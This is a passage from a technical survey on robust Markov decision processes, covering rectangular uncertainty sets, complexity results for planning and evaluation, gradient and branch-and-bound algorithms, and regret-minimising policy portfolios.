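Computing the guaranteed value can still be hard. Suppose that play in the maximum-cut chain returns to the start after each round. There is only one policy, so it is optimal, but its worst-case average reward depends on the largest number of pairs that a split can separate.

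### Losses during learning

A policy can have the best possible average reward and still lose a lot of reward in total. Suppose one action always earns 1 and another always earns 0. A policy that plays the second action at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on has a long-run average reward of 1, but after a million steps it has earned 1,000 less than a policy that always plays the first.

Wang and Si measure such losses by the transient value, which compares the total reward collected so far with what the guaranteed average would have produced by then, taking the worst case over kernels as play continues. A typical learning algorithm keeps exploring, so its shortfall can grow like √T and its transient value can be minus infinity.

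One policy with memory keeps its shortfall bounded. It runs in periods, with period j lasting 2ʲ steps. It begins each period with the best stationary policy for the worst kernel, while a statistical test checks whether the observed transitions fit that kernel. If the test rejects the kernel, the policy switches to a learning algorithm until the period ends. The probability that the test wrongly rejects the kernel in period j is at most 2^(−ζj), for some chosen ζ > 1.

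If the worst kernel is the true one, false alarms are so rare that the total expected loss from them is finite, even though the periods keep getting longer. If another kernel is true, the test usually detects this quickly. The learning algorithm then earns more per step than the guaranteed average, and this surplus eventually exceeds the reward lost to learning.

With rewards between 0 and 1, the transient value is at least

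−(2^ζ / (2^ζ − 1)) · D − 1 / (2^(ζ−1) − 1),

where D is the largest difference that the starting state makes to the total reward under the worst kernel and its best stationary policy. For ζ = 3 the bound is about −1.14D − 0.33, and as ζ grows it approaches −D.

This result also requires a single worst kernel whose best stationary policy either visits every state again and again or produces visibly different transitions under every other kernel. The two-kernel example has no single worst kernel, because both kernels allow the same average reward, even though learning which one is true loses only half a point in total. The bound compares the policy with the guaranteed average, not with α(P) for the true kernel. If the true kernel allows a higher average, the policy can meet the bound and still earn much less in total than someone who knew the kernel from the start.

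## Which restrictions on the uncertainty make planning tractable?

Rectangular uncertainty sets make planning tractable, in the sense that a computer can get as close as desired to the best policy in reasonable time. Among convex sets, they are the only ones for which the Bellman equation is correct for all rewards. Some looser restrictions let one unknown quantity affect several states, but they work only under extra conditions on the rewards or on what the decision maker can see.

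### The cost of value iteration

Robust value iteration multiplies the error by at most γ in each round. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the first guess is zero everywhere, the error starts at no more than 1/(1 − γ). Getting it down to 0.01 takes:

| Discount factor γ | Rounds needed |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 66 |
| 0.99 | 917 |
| 0.999 | 11,508 |

With an sa-rectangular set, each round requires finding the worst row for every state-action pair. If linear inequalities define the permitted rows, this is a small linear program. It is easier still when each probability simply has its own lower and upper limit. Nature first gives every next state its lower limit, then distributes the remaining probability in order of value, worst first, up to each state's upper limit. For next states worth 0, 5 and 10, with each probability between 0.2 and 0.5, the worst row is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), which has an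 expected value of 3.5.

If the uncertainty set is convex and s-rectangular, each round solves a one-step game in every state. This game is also a linear program if linear inequalities define the set.

Adding another 9 to the discount factor γ, such as by changing it from 0.99 to 0.999, lengthens the input by one digit but multiplies the number of rounds of value iteration by more than ten. Value iteration therefore runs in polynomial time only when γ is fixed in advance.

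### The exact problem

Suilen and Pérez (2026), in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, studied the exact problem of deciding whether some policy guarantees a return of at least a given number κ. They assumed that linear inequalities describe nature's options, as they usually do in practice. Inequalities make the problem harder than a list of corners would, because a few inequalities can define a set with an enormous number of corners.

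For sa-rectangular sets they proved that the problem is in NP. Some stationary deterministic policy is optimal, so the proof of a "yes" is such a policy, and a linear program checks it. The worst-case values of a policy π are the largest numbers v(s) that satisfy

v(s) ≤ r(s, π(s)) + γ Σ p(s′) v(s′)

for every permitted row p. That is infinitely many constraints, but linear-programming duality replaces them with a short list that uses a few extra variables.

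A "no" answer also has a short proof. Under an sa-rectangular set, a single worst-case kernel limits every policy, so if no policy guarantees κ, this kernel keeps the value of every policy below κ. Its rows can be corners of the uncertainty sets, so they have short descriptions, and solving the ordinary MDP with this kernel confirms that no policy reaches κ. A problem with short proofs for both "yes" and "no" answers is unlikely to be NP-hard, because every problem in NP would then have short proofs for both answers.

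Still, the exact problem is at least as hard as deciding who wins a parity game, in which two players move a token around a network forever. Each point in the network has a whole number and belongs to one player, who chooses where the token goes next. The winner depends on whether the highest number that comes up infinitely often is even or odd. A known reduction turns a parity game into a game in which one player tries to maximise a discounted sum of rewards and the other to minimise it. Suilen and Pérez turn that game into a robust MDP by letting nature pick any distribution over the points that the minimising player could move to. Nature can always do equally well by putting all the probability on one point, so the robust MDP has the same value as the game.

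When Suilen and Pérez wrote, the fastest known algorithms for parity games took quasi-polynomial time, which grows slightly faster than any polynomial. They described whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists as a long-standing open question.

The robust MDPs built from parity games need discount factors that approach 1 as the games grow. For a fixed discount factor, Suilen and Pérez show that robust policy iteration solves the problem exactly in polynomial time. The algorithm evaluates the current policy with a linear program, switches to the best action in each state, discards actions it can rule out, and repeats until the policy stops improving.

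They also considered whether the method is strongly polynomial, meaning that the number of arithmetic steps does not depend on how many digits the numbers have. They noted that it would be, for a fixed discount factor, if a strongly polynomial algorithm replaced its linear programs. Other researchers had recently found such an algorithm for uncertainty sets that limit only the largest error in any single probability.

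In practice, policy iteration needs few rounds. Suilen and Pérez used it to compute bisimulation metrics, which measure how different two states of an MDP are. They proved that this distance equals the optimal value of a robust MDP whose states are pairs of the original states. On a problem with 625 pairs, value iteration took 333 seconds and 143 rounds, while policy iteration took 15 seconds and about 7 rounds. With 10,000 pairs, value iteration took 5,298 seconds and policy iteration took 392. With 160,000 pairs, value iteration was still running after two hours, and policy iteration ran out of memory because it evaluates a policy with a single large linear program.

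For convex s-rectangular sets, the upper bound is only PSPACE. The best policy may have irrational entries, so it may be impossible to write it down exactly and check it. The question can instead be expressed as a statement about real numbers, that there exist action probabilities and values such that certain inequalities hold for all permitted rows. Statements of this form can be decided with a polynomial amount of memory.

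### Why the Bellman equation needs rectangularity

The Bellman equation lets nature minimise separately in each state. If the uncertainty set links the states, the minima may come from different transition kernels. In the earlier example, staying in the same state earns 1, and the next state is s₀ with the same probability p from both states. Suppose γ = 0, so that only the first reward counts, and a fair coin decides the starting state. The Bellman equation uses p = 0 in s₀ and p = 1 in s₁, which gives a value of 0, but any single p gives ½p + ½(1 − p) = ½.

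Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024), in *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proved that something like this happens for every convex set that is not rectangular. Their theorem is about evaluating a fixed policy, and Grand-Clément later proved a version for planning. It uses the convex hull of the uncertainty set, which consists of all weighted averages of the set's members. If the set is closed, the Bellman equation gives the best guarantee over the hull, for every choice of rewards, starting distribution and discount factor, exactly when the hull is s-rectangular.

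The proof relies on a property that Grand-Clément and colleagues call simultaneous solvability. An uncertainty set has this property if, for any scores U(s, a, s′) assigned to the moves, a single kernel in the set minimises the expected score, summed over actions, in every state.

First, suppose that the Bellman equation always gives the right worst case. Use the scores as rewards, set γ = 0, start in a state chosen uniformly at random, and consider the policy that plays all actions with equal probability. The true worst case averages the rewards over states under one kernel, whereas the Bellman equation averages the separate minima. The two can agree only if one kernel attains every minimum, so simultaneous solvability holds. (For planning, Grand-Clément first adjusts the rewards so that playing all actions with equal probability is the best policy.)

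Next, suppose that simultaneous solvability holds but the hull is not s-rectangular. Then some kernel Q lies outside the hull even though its rows in each state are permitted when that state is considered alone. Because the hull is closed and convex, some choice of scores gives Q a lower total than every kernel in the hull. But Q's score in each state is at least that state's minimum, and by simultaneous solvability a single kernel in the set attains all these minima. That kernel's total is therefore no higher than Q's, which is a contradiction.

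The theorem refers to the convex hull because a linear score has the same worst case over a set as over its convex hull. For example, consider two states, s₀ and s₁, with one action each, and let p and q be the probabilities of moving to s₀ from s₀ and from s₁. The set of pairs (p, q) that contains only (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 1) and (½, ½) is not s-rectangular, because it allows p = 0 and q = ½ separately but not together. Its convex hull is the full unit square, which is s-rectangular. The Bellman equation still gives the right worst case for the original set, because at least one of the four corners is always as bad as (½, ½) or worse.

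### One policy for every starting point

A uniformly optimal policy is best from every starting distribution, so nobody needs to know where the process starts. Grand-Clément proves that guaranteeing such a policy also requires rectangularity. If there are at least two states and two actions, and the uncertainty set is closed and convex, a uniformly optimal policy exists for all rewards and discount factors exactly when the set is s-rectangular. Guaranteeing one that never randomises requires the set's hull to be sa-rectangular.

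In the earlier example with states X and Y, the best way to act in Y depends on whether play might have started in X. This happens even though γ = 0, so planning ahead isn't the cause. The Bellman equation sets p = 1 in X and p = 0 in Y and gives both states a value of 0, but the true guarantee is ¼ when a fair coin picks the starting state.

The general proof also uses only γ = 0. If the set is not s-rectangular, there are rewards for which nature's best reply is one kernel when play starts in a certain state and another when the starting state is random, because a random start forces it to compromise between states. Grand-Clément chooses the rewards so that a uniformly optimal policy would have to use every action in that state. Such a policy is optimal against a kernel only if all the actions do equally well against it, which fixes the action probabilities. The two kernels fix them at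 different values, so no uniformly optimal policy exists.

### Shared factors

The necessity theorem demands a correct Bellman equation for all rewards, so a looser restriction might still work for some of them. The best-known candidate is r-rectangularity, which Goh and colleagues introduced in their study of cancer screening. It assumes that there are r unknown distributions over next states, w₁ to wᵣ, called factors. Each row is a weighted average of them:

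P(s′ | s, a) = Σᵢ uᵢ(s, a) wᵢ(s′).

The weights uᵢ(s, a) are known, and nature chooses each factor independently from its own set. With one factor, every state-action pair has the same transition row. With one factor per state-action pair, the set is sa-rectangular. Between these extremes, a few factors can determine hundreds of rows.

Goh and colleagues gave a fast way to evaluate a policy under this assumption, and Goyal and Grand-Clément gave a fast way to find the best policy, which can be deterministic. Both results hold if each reward depends only on the current state and action, because the worst choice of a factor is then the same for every row that uses it. Grand-Clément and colleagues complain that papers often repeat these results without this condition.

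The condition is hard to avoid by rewriting the problem. Enlarging the state to record the last move, and delaying each reward by one step, would make the same factor appear as a different distribution after each state and action. These copies would have to agree, so the enlarged set would no longer be r-rectangular.

The Bellman equation for a fixed policy always computes the worst case over the smallest rectangular set that contains 𝒰. When the equation is also correct for 𝒰, the two worst cases are equal, so linking states through shared factors does not make the policy's guarantee any less pessimistic.

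Suppose a patient is either Healthy or Sick, and each step in Healthy earns 1. The next state is Healthy with a probability p between 0.3 and 0.7, which is the same in both states. Starting in Healthy with γ = 0.9, the worst-case return is 1 + 9 · 0.3 = 3.7. Letting p differ between the states doesn't change this, because the worst value is 0.3 in both. The requirement that p be the same does matter if the reward is instead earned by staying in the same state and p can be anything from 0 to 1. The worst-case return is then 4.99 with a single p and 0 with separate ones. The robust Bellman equation uses the worst p for each state separately, so it wrongly gives 0 when p must be the same in both.

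Shared factors can still be useful for estimation, because observations from many states provide information about the same few distributions. Grand-Clément and colleagues accept that such models are relevant for describing uncertainty, but argue that evaluating a policy with them gives the same result as evaluating it with a rectangular set.

A larger family of uncertainty sets behaves the same way. In this family, nature can also vary the weights, as long as it chooses them independently for each state. The family includes s-rectangular sets, r-rectangular sets, and sets that are s-rectangular in some states and r-rectangular in the rest. The method finds the best stationary policy, but a policy with memory may do better because these sets are not always convex.

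### One factor can be enough for NP-hardness

r-rectangular sets lose these advantages if rewards depend on the next state. The betting example has only one factor, yet its best policy needs memory. Evaluating a fixed policy is also NP-hard, even with one factor. In the notes of November 2026, Grand-Clément credits ChatGPT with finding the hardness proof.

The maximum clique problem shows why. A clique is a set of points in a network that are all linked to one another, and finding the size k of the largest clique is NP-hard. The corresponding chain has one state per point and a single action. Nature may choose any distribution w over the points, and from every state the next state is i with probability wᵢ. Moving between two linked points costs 1, and every other move costs nothing. Play begins in an extra state that the process leaves at no cost and never revisits.

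From step 1 onwards, each state is a fresh draw from w. The return is therefore

−(γ/(1 − γ)) · Σ wᵢwⱼ,

where the sum covers all ordered pairs of linked points. Nature wants this sum to be as large as possible.

Suppose w gives positive probability to two unlinked points. Moving probability from one to the other changes the sum linearly, because no term multiplies their probabilities together. Nature can therefore move all the probability from one of them to the other without lowering the sum. Repeating this leaves a w that is positive only on a clique. The sum is then the probability that two independent draws from w differ, which is highest when all the points of the clique are equally likely. So the largest possible sum is 1 − 1/k, where k is the size of the largest clique, as Motzkin and Straus proved in 1965.

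For γ = 0.9 the worst-case return is −9(1 − 1/k), where k is the size of the largest clique. This is −4.5 if the clique has two points, −6 if it has three and −6.75 if it has four, so computing the worst case gives k. If each cost depended only on the current state, the return would be linear in w, and nature could put all the probability on the state with the highest cost.

### A limited number of changes

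Mannor, Mebel and Xu proposed a different model in 2012, called "lightning does not strike twice", in which nature can depart from an estimated kernel only a limited number of times. This captures the idea that estimates may be wrong in some places but are unlikely to be wrong everywhere.

Here is an illustration with ten stages and no discounting. At each stage the decision maker chooses between a safe action that earns 0.5 and a risky one that earns 1 with an estimated probability of 0.8. Nature can cut that probability to 0.2, but at no more than D stages. Suppose that the decision maker learns after each stage whether nature used one of its changes. Then all they need to remember is how many changes remain. Let V(n, d) be the best guarantee with n stages and d changes left, and let x be the probability of playing the risky action. For d of at least 1,

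V(n, d) = maxₓ min{ 0.5 + 0.3x + V(n − 1, d), 0.5 − 0.3x + V(n − 1, d − 1) }.

The first term applies if nature makes no change at the stage, and the second applies if it does. With no changes left, the risky action is always best, so V(n, 0) = 0.8n.

| Changes allowed, D | Always playing the risky action | Best guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 8.00 |
| 1 | 7.4 | 7.40 |
| 2 | 6.8 | 6.81 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 5.37 |
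| 10 | 2.0 | 5.00 |

The last row is the rectangular case, in which nature can change every stage and the decision maker's best policy is to always play safe. If nature can make only one change, a decision maker who plans with a rectangular set gets 5 when 7.4 is achievable.

Mannor, Mebel and Xu later generalised the idea to k-rectangular sets. Once the rows for some of the states are known, nature is left with one of at most k possible sets of options in the other states. An s-rectangular set has k = 1, because the known rows don't restrict the others. A limit of D changes gives k = D + 1, because only the number of changes left matters. The best policy may depend on the past, but adding nature's current set of options to the state makes it possible to compute the policy efficiently.

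According to Grand-Clément and colleagues, the results for k-rectangular sets hold for problems with finitely many steps and require the decision maker to see the actual transition probabilities along the way. This is a strong assumption, since a decision maker normally sees only where the process went. For example, planning is NP-hard in the usual model when the uncertainty set is a list of two kernels. If the decision maker could see the probabilities, they would identify the true kernel at the first place where the two differ, and from then on the problem would be an ordinary MDP.

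Tractability also depends on when nature chooses which states to change. In the ten-stage example, the process is certain to reach every stage, so nature can plan its changes in advance. When the route is random, nature can save its changes for states that come up if it waits to see where the process goes. If it must name the D states before play starts, evaluating a fixed policy is NP-hard again.

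To see this, take a network whose links all run between a left side and a right side. The process first visits a random point on the left. If nature has changed that point, the process follows each of its links to the right side with the same small probability. If nature has also changed the point it reaches there, the decision maker loses 1. Otherwise the process ends with no loss. The expected loss is proportional to the number of links between changed points, so nature has to choose the D points with the most links among them, which is an NP-hard problem.

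### When only the rewards are uncertain

Uncertainty in the rewards alone is much easier to handle, and it needs no rectangularity. For any policy, let μ(s, a) be the discounted number of times that it is expected to take action a in state s. If r(s, a) is the expected reward for that choice, the return is Σ μ(s, a) r(s, a), which is linear in the rewards. The numbers μ(s, a) are never negative, and they satisfy

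Σₐ μ(s′, a) = p₀(s′) + γ Σ μ(s, a) P(s′ | s, a)

for every state s′, where p₀ is the starting distribution and the sum on the right runs over all states and actions. Conversely, any numbers that satisfy these conditions come from a stationary policy, which plays a in s with probability proportional to μ(s, a).

Policies with memory satisfy the same conditions, so for each one there is a stationary policy with the same return under every reward function, and memory does not improve the worst-case return. Finding the best policy means choosing μ to maximise the minimum of a set of linear functions, one for each possible reward function. This is a linear program if the set of possible reward functions is finite or a polytope.

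This argument fails when the transition probabilities are uncertain, because the conditions on μ depend on P. Changing the kernel changes which frequencies are possible, and a stationary policy that matches another policy's frequencies under one kernel may not match them under a different one.

The Bellman equation can still fail when only the rewards are uncertain. Grand-Clément rebuilds the X and Y example with known transitions and one unknown number in the rewards, and again no policy is best from every start. Planning is still tractable because the linear program uses the starting distribution.

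This result assumes that the decision maker does not see the rewards. Suppose there is one state with two actions. One action always earns 1 and the other always earns 0, and nature decides which is which. With γ = 0.9, tossing a coin at every step guarantees an expected return of 5. A decision maker who sees the first reward can stick with the better action afterwards and guarantee 9.5. If the set of possible rewards is convex, nature can set both rewards to ½, and seeing them no longer helps.

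Randomising matters as well. As Wu and colleagues showed, finding the best deterministic policy can be NP-hard even when only the rewards are uncertain.

Problems can return when rewards and transitions in the same state are uncertain together. Suppose that one unknown number λ, between 0 and 1, is both the probability of reaching a state and the reward for getting there. The expected reward is λ², which is ¼ at λ = ½, while the average of its values at λ = 0 and λ = 1 is ½. A convex set of rewards and probabilities can therefore behave like a nonconvex one, and the theorem that makes stationary policies optimal does not apply directly.

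### How pessimistic is a rectangular set?

With data from many states, a rectangular set can be far more pessimistic than the evidence justifies. Suppose a process passes through 100 states, once each, and each pays 1 with an unknown probability. The decision maker has 625 observations of each state, and half of them paid in every case. Each estimate is then 0.5 with a standard error of 0.02, and the expected total, ignoring discounting, is 50. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, there are several ways to make a statement that holds with 95% confidence:

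| What the 95% statement limits | Worst-case total |
|---|---|
| The error in each state separately (rectangular) | 43.4 |
| The sum of the squared errors over all states | 47.8 |
| The error in the total only | 49.7 |

For all 100 separate intervals to hold at once with 95% confidence, each needs a margin of about 3.3 standard errors. Nature then uses the full margin in every state, which lowers the total by 6.6. If the sum of squared errors is limited instead, nature has to spread the error across the states, at a little over one standard error each. This smaller error better reflects the uncertainty in the total, because errors in different states mostly cancel.

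The gap widens as the number of states grows. With 10,000 such states, the rectangular guarantee is 18% below the estimate, while the 95% bound on the total is less than 0.1% below it. The linked sets are easy to work with in this example because the process visits every state exactly once and the total is linear in the unknown probabilities. When those probabilities also affect how the process moves between states, solving a Bellman equation no longer finds the worst case, because the limit on the combined error links the states.

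## What do algorithms achieve on the hard problems?

When an uncertainty set links the rows of different states, solving a Bellman equation does not give the best policy, so algorithms search over policies and kernels directly. On small test problems they find good policies, sometimes much better than policies computed with rectangular sets. The algorithms rarely establish how far their policies are from the best one.

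### Searching for a worst kernel

Li and colleagues use two nested loops. The inner loop looks for the kernel that gives the current policy the highest cost. The outer loop then changes the policy slightly to lower its cost under that kernel.

They offer two methods for the inner loop. The first is a Frank–Wolfe method, a standard technique for optimising over a convex set. It computes the slope of the cost at the current kernel, treats the cost as a linear function with that slope, finds the permitted kernel that maximises this function, and moves part of the way there. It stops when the linear estimate promises a gain of at most ε. With costs between 0 and 1, this takes at most

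8γ² / (ε²(1 − γ)⁵)

steps. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01 that is 6.5 billion, though in tests the method stopped much sooner.

The method may stop at a kernel that is not the worst one. For example, it would stop immediately at the halfway kernel in the square from the Hamiltonian-cycle proof. Li and colleagues bound the error by C(2ε + δ). Here δ measures how far the set is from being s-rectangular. It is the extra gain that the linear estimate would predict if nature could choose rows for each state separately. C is the largest ratio between how often two kernels visit the same state. If the set is s-rectangular, δ is zero and the method gets as close as desired to the worst case. Otherwise, part of the error bound remains however long the method runs.

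The second method, projected Langevin dynamics, adds random noise to each uphill step and moves the result back into the set if it has left. The noise lets the method escape from places like the halfway kernel in the square. After enough steps, it is likely to be near a worst kernel, for any convex set. But the number of steps in the guarantee grows exponentially with the number of unknown parameters, as expected for an NP-hard problem.

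### The property behind the global guarantees

The outer loop is ordinary gradient descent. The slope of the cost with respect to π(a | s) is the discounted number of visits to s times the expected future cost of taking a there. Each step moves the policy against this slope, then adjusts the probabilities so that they sum to 1 again.

In an ordinary MDP, such a method cannot get stuck at a bad policy if play can start in any state. The reason is that the cost J then satisfies gradient dominance:

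J(π) − J(π*) ≤ D · G(π), with D = 1 / ((1 − γ) · minₛ μ(s)),

where π* is the best policy and μ(s) is the probability of starting in s. G(π) is the largest improvement that the slope at π promises for a move to any other policy. If the slope promises nothing, π is already optimal.

The proof compares two sums of per-state gains. The true gain from switching to π* weights each state by how often π* visits it, while the slope weights it by how often π does. Since π visits each state s at least μ(s) times and π* visits it at most 1/(1 − γ) times, the two weights differ by a factor of at most D.

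With several candidate kernels, each kernel's cost still has this property, but the maximum of these costs may not. In the example of Kitamura and colleagues, a gradient method stalls at a policy that always plays a₂ and costs 0.505, although always playing a₁ costs 0.1. Playing a₁ more often in s₁ lowers the cost under P₁ at a rate of 0.04 per unit of probability, but raises it under P₂ at a rate of 7.33. In s₂, the effects under the two kernels are swapped.

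When two kernels tie, as they do here, a gradient method can use the slope of either kernel or any average of the two. If the slopes are 1 and −1, their average can be 0, although neither slope is 0. Kitamura and colleagues trace the error in an earlier paper led by Kitamura to a step that omits this possibility. They also found a sign error in a 2023 proof by Wang, Ho and Petrik.

The proof by Li and colleagues has the first kind of gap. They infer from a small average of slopes that some single worst kernel has a small slope. Their claim that the outer loop gets within ε of the best policy in a number of steps proportional to 1/ε⁴ depends on this inference. The two-kernel example does not directly refute their theorem, because they assume a solid set of parameters instead of a finite list, but the theorem lacks a valid proof.

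### When gradient methods do work

Kitamura and colleagues prove that gradient dominance holds, again if play can start in any state, under either of two conditions:

- For every policy, all the worst models share the same transition kernel. Their costs may differ.
- For every policy, one of the worst models gives every state-action pair at least as high an expected cost as the other worst models do.

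The first condition covers problems where only the costs are uncertain. If the costs are known and the kernels form a finite list, this condition is very restrictive, because by Li's result one kernel must be the worst for every policy. The second condition covers sa-rectangular sets, and r-rectangular sets when the costs are known. For these sets, an action that improves the policy under the dominant model also improves it under all the tied models.

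One way to make the worst kernel unique is to penalize nature for departing from the estimated kernel. If the penalty grows with the squared distance and is large enough, nature has a single best reply over any convex set, and finding it becomes a convex problem. But this changes the original problem, since a large penalty may keep nature close to the estimate.

Under either condition, the number of steps the method needs grows at most in proportion to 1/ε⁴, but the bound also contains the factor (1 − γ)⁻¹⁸, which is 10¹⁸ for γ = 0.9. Kitamura and colleagues conjecture that gradient dominance holds for all s-rectangular sets, but the question is open.

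### Tests on small problems

Li and colleagues first compared their two inner methods on a 5 × 5 grid, where an agent tries to reach one corner and avoid another. They evaluated a policy that moves at random, with γ = 0.9. The two methods agreed when the uncertainty set was sa-rectangular. They also agreed on a large ellipsoidal set that links all the rows, but on a small one the Langevin method found kernels with a higher cost. On 2 × 2 grids, the worst cost that the Langevin method found was up to 80% higher than the other method's.

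The Langevin method took 5 to 7 minutes to evaluate this one policy, and the Frank–Wolfe method took 8 to 33 minutes. Both return an actual kernel, so the cost they report cannot exceed the true worst case, but it may be below it by an unknown amount. The ellipsoid has 2,400 unknown parameters, and the Langevin method ran for only 100 steps, far too few for its guarantee to apply.

Li and colleagues tested the full algorithm on a machine-replacement problem with ten states, two actions and γ = 0.8. The decision maker sees n past transitions, builds a confidence region that links the states, and computes a robust policy. They measured the policy's cost under the true kernel, where the best possible cost is 5.98. They compared it with the 2013 method of Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem, which replaces the hard inner problem with an approximation that is accurate only for small uncertainty sets.

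| Unknown parameters | Observations | Cost with the 2013 method | Cost with the nested loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | 6.04–6.06 | 6.02 |
| 25 | 500 | 13.44–19.29 | 6.48–8.40 |
| 25 | 5,000 | 6.50–6.64 | 6.23–6.49 |

The ranges cover four confidence levels from 80% to 99%. With 25 unknowns, the nested loops took 179 seconds on average and the 2013 method took 351 seconds.

Earlier experiments on the same problem compared the 2013 method with rectangular sets. Under the true kernel, the policy from the smallest s-rectangular set containing the confidence region cost up to 30% more than the 2013 method's policy, and the one from the smallest sa-rectangular set cost up to 60% more. Linked sets did better in these comparisons, but a policy with a low cost under the true kernel can still be far from the robust optimum, because the algorithms are designed to minimise worst-case cost.

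### One limit on the total error

Some linked sets have a simpler structure. Kumar and colleagues study the set of all kernels within a total distance β of an estimate P̂. They measure distance with an Lp norm, which is the p-th root of the sum of the p-th powers of all the absolute errors. They had argued that the 2013 hardness proof does not cover these sets.

The method splits the total error into a budget b(s, a) for each state-action pair. Each split gives an sa-rectangular set, and the original set is the union of all these sets. In any such rectangular set, the worst kernel shifts every row in the same direction k, by an amount b(s, a). Nature therefore has to choose only the budgets and one direction. With 100 states and 10 actions, that is 1,100 numbers instead of 100,000.

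The worst-case return is then

J − γ · max over b and k of [ (k · v)(d · b) / (1 + γ k · v_b) ].

Here J, v and d are the return, the state values and the discounted visit frequencies under the estimate. The factor k · v is the value lost per unit of shift, and d · b is the error budget weighted by how often the policy uses each row. The denominator corrects for how the shifts change later visits. In it, v_b lists the values the states would have if the rewards were the budgets b.

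The patient is either Healthy or Sick and earns 1 for each step in Healthy, with γ = 0.9 and an estimated probability of 0.5 of being Healthy next from either state. Starting in Healthy, the return under the estimate is 5.5. If nature can lower each probability by up to 0.2, the return falls to 3.7. If instead the squares of the two reductions must sum to at most 0.04, nature minimizes the return by lowering the probability by about 0.12 in Healthy and 0.16 in Sick, and the return is 4.21.

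Kumar and colleagues turned the formula into an evaluation algorithm and report that it clearly outperformed brute-force search. According to Wang and Si, this line of work has produced a polynomial-time evaluation method for p = 1.

However, Kumar and colleagues assume that β is small enough for every table in the set to be a valid kernel, which is a serious limitation. It rules out models with impossible transitions, because no estimated probability can be zero. In a model with 1,000 states, every row has an entry of at most 0.001, so with p = 2 the total error for the whole table can be only about 0.001. Larger sets would need a constraint that keeps probabilities from being negative, which the formula does not include.

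### Exact methods for a list of kernels

For a multi-model MDP, where the kernels form an explicit list, mixed-integer programming can find the best deterministic Markovian policy. This is linear programming with some variables restricted to 0 or 1. One 0–1 variable for each state, time step and action indicates whether the policy takes that action. Other variables hold the value of each state at each step under each kernel, and linear constraints link these values to the chosen actions. The program can maximize the average return over the kernels or the worst-case return, which is represented by a variable constrained to be at most the return under each kernel.

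Most solvers for such programs use branch and bound. They fix one decision at a time, compute a bound on what the remaining decisions could achieve, and discard a branch when its bound is no better than the best policy found so far. In Li's construction with the numbers 1, 1 and 3, the search ends immediately. Whichever action the policy takes for the number 3, its cost under one of the kernels is at least 3, and some policy has a worst-case cost of exactly 3.

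With 50 numbers of nearly equal size, the same bound discards no branches until about 25 numbers are in one group, and by then there are tens of millions of branches. Better bounds help on many instances, but no known bound prevents the number of branches from growing exponentially on all of them.

The programs also grow quickly. Denton's diabetes problem, with 4,096 states, 64 actions and 40 steps, would need about 10.5 million 0–1 variables. Su and Petrik (2024), in *Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming*, note that such programs can solve small instances exactly, given enough time, but are hard to scale.

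For larger instances, Su and Petrik propose a heuristic that maximises the average return. An earlier heuristic works backwards through time and picks the action with the best weighted average value, using the same kernel weights in every state. This ignores the evidence that the current state gives about the kernel. Su and Petrik instead compute the joint probability of each kernel and state at each time step under the current policy. They use these probabilities as weights to update the policy, then repeat both steps.

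In the example with the irrational answer, suppose that p is 0 or 1 with equal probability and the decision maker has two chances to leave s₀. Playing a₂ both times has an average return of 1. But a decision maker still in s₀ after playing a₂ must be facing p = 1, so the new weights make a₁ the better second choice, and the average rises to 1.25. If the heuristic starts from a₁ followed by a₂, which also averages 1, it can stay there, because changing either choice alone does not raise the average. Su and Petrik prove that each round never lowers the return and that their heuristic never does worse than the earlier one, but they do not guarantee that it finds the best policy.

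### Does minimising regret make planning easier?

Since the worst-case return can be both pessimistic and hard to compute, one might try a different objective. Two alternatives have already come up: the average over a list of kernels is still NP-hard to maximise, and the long-run average reward allows learning to replace planning only if mistakes are reversible. A third is the robust regret of a policy,

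max over P in 𝒰 of [ R*(P) − R(π, P) ],

where R*(P) is the best return for someone who knows P.

Minimising the maximum regret can lead to a different action from maximising worst-case performance. Suppose a one-step problem offers action A, which succeeds with a probability between 0.4 and 0.9, and action B, which succeeds with a probability between 0.5 and 0.6. B has the better worst case, but its regret is up to 0.4 if A's success probability is 0.9, while A's regret is at most 0.2. Choosing A with probability ⅔ and B otherwise reduces the maximum regret to about 0.13. So the policy that minimises maximum regret may have to randomise even when the uncertainty set is sa-rectangular.

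Engelen, Junges and colleagues (2026) show in *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* that, even for sa-rectangular sets, checking whether a given policy's regret is at most some number is coNP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose "no" answers have quickly checkable proofs. Finding the stationary policy with the least regret is both NP-hard and coNP-hard. By contrast, evaluating a policy's worst-case return is easy for these sets.

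Rectangularity does not help because nature must choose a kernel that is bad for the chosen policy but good for some rival, and the two policies may use the same rows. The coNP-hardness proof builds two such policies from a logical formula. Nature chooses true or false separately for each appearance of a variable. The first policy earns 1 if these choices satisfy every clause. The second picks a variable at random and loses 1 if all its appearances agree. The gap between the two returns can reach 2 if the formula is satisfiable, and otherwise it is at most 2 − 1/n, where n is the number of variables. Engelen and colleagues then modify the problem so that the first policy is optimal under every kernel, which makes the gap equal to the second policy's regret plus a known constant.

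The results for general polytopes use two complexity classes related to ∃ℝ. ∀ℝ contains questions of whether a formula holds for all real values of its variables, and ∃∀ℝ contains questions of whether some of the variables can be given real values that make the formula hold for all real values of the rest.

| Problem | sa-rectangular set | General polytope |
|---|---|---|
| Check one policy's regret | coNP-hard, in ∀ℝ | ∀ℝ-complete |
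| Find the policy with the least regret | NP-hard and coNP-hard, in ∃∀ℝ | ∀ℝ-hard, in ∃∀ℝ |
| Check the regret of a set of policies | ∀ℝ-complete | ∀ℝ-complete |
| Find the best set of at most k policies | At least as hard as for one policy | ∃∀ℝ-complete |

For general polytopes, checking one policy's regret is no harder than checking its worst-case return, which is already complete for ∃ℝ, the complement class of ∀ℝ. Switching to regret adds the most difficulty where the worst-case problem was easy.

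### Policy portfolios

The last two rows of the table concern a proposal by Engelen and colleagues to compute several policies in advance and choose among them during use. The regret of such a portfolio is how much worse its best policy performs than the best possible policy for the true kernel. Suppose each policy is a setting c, chosen from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/8, that succeeds with probability 1 − (p − c)² for an unknown p between 0 and 1. The single setting ½ has a regret of up to 1/4. A portfolio of 0, ½ and 1 reduces this maximum to 1/16, and five evenly spaced settings from 0 to 1 reduce it to 1/64.

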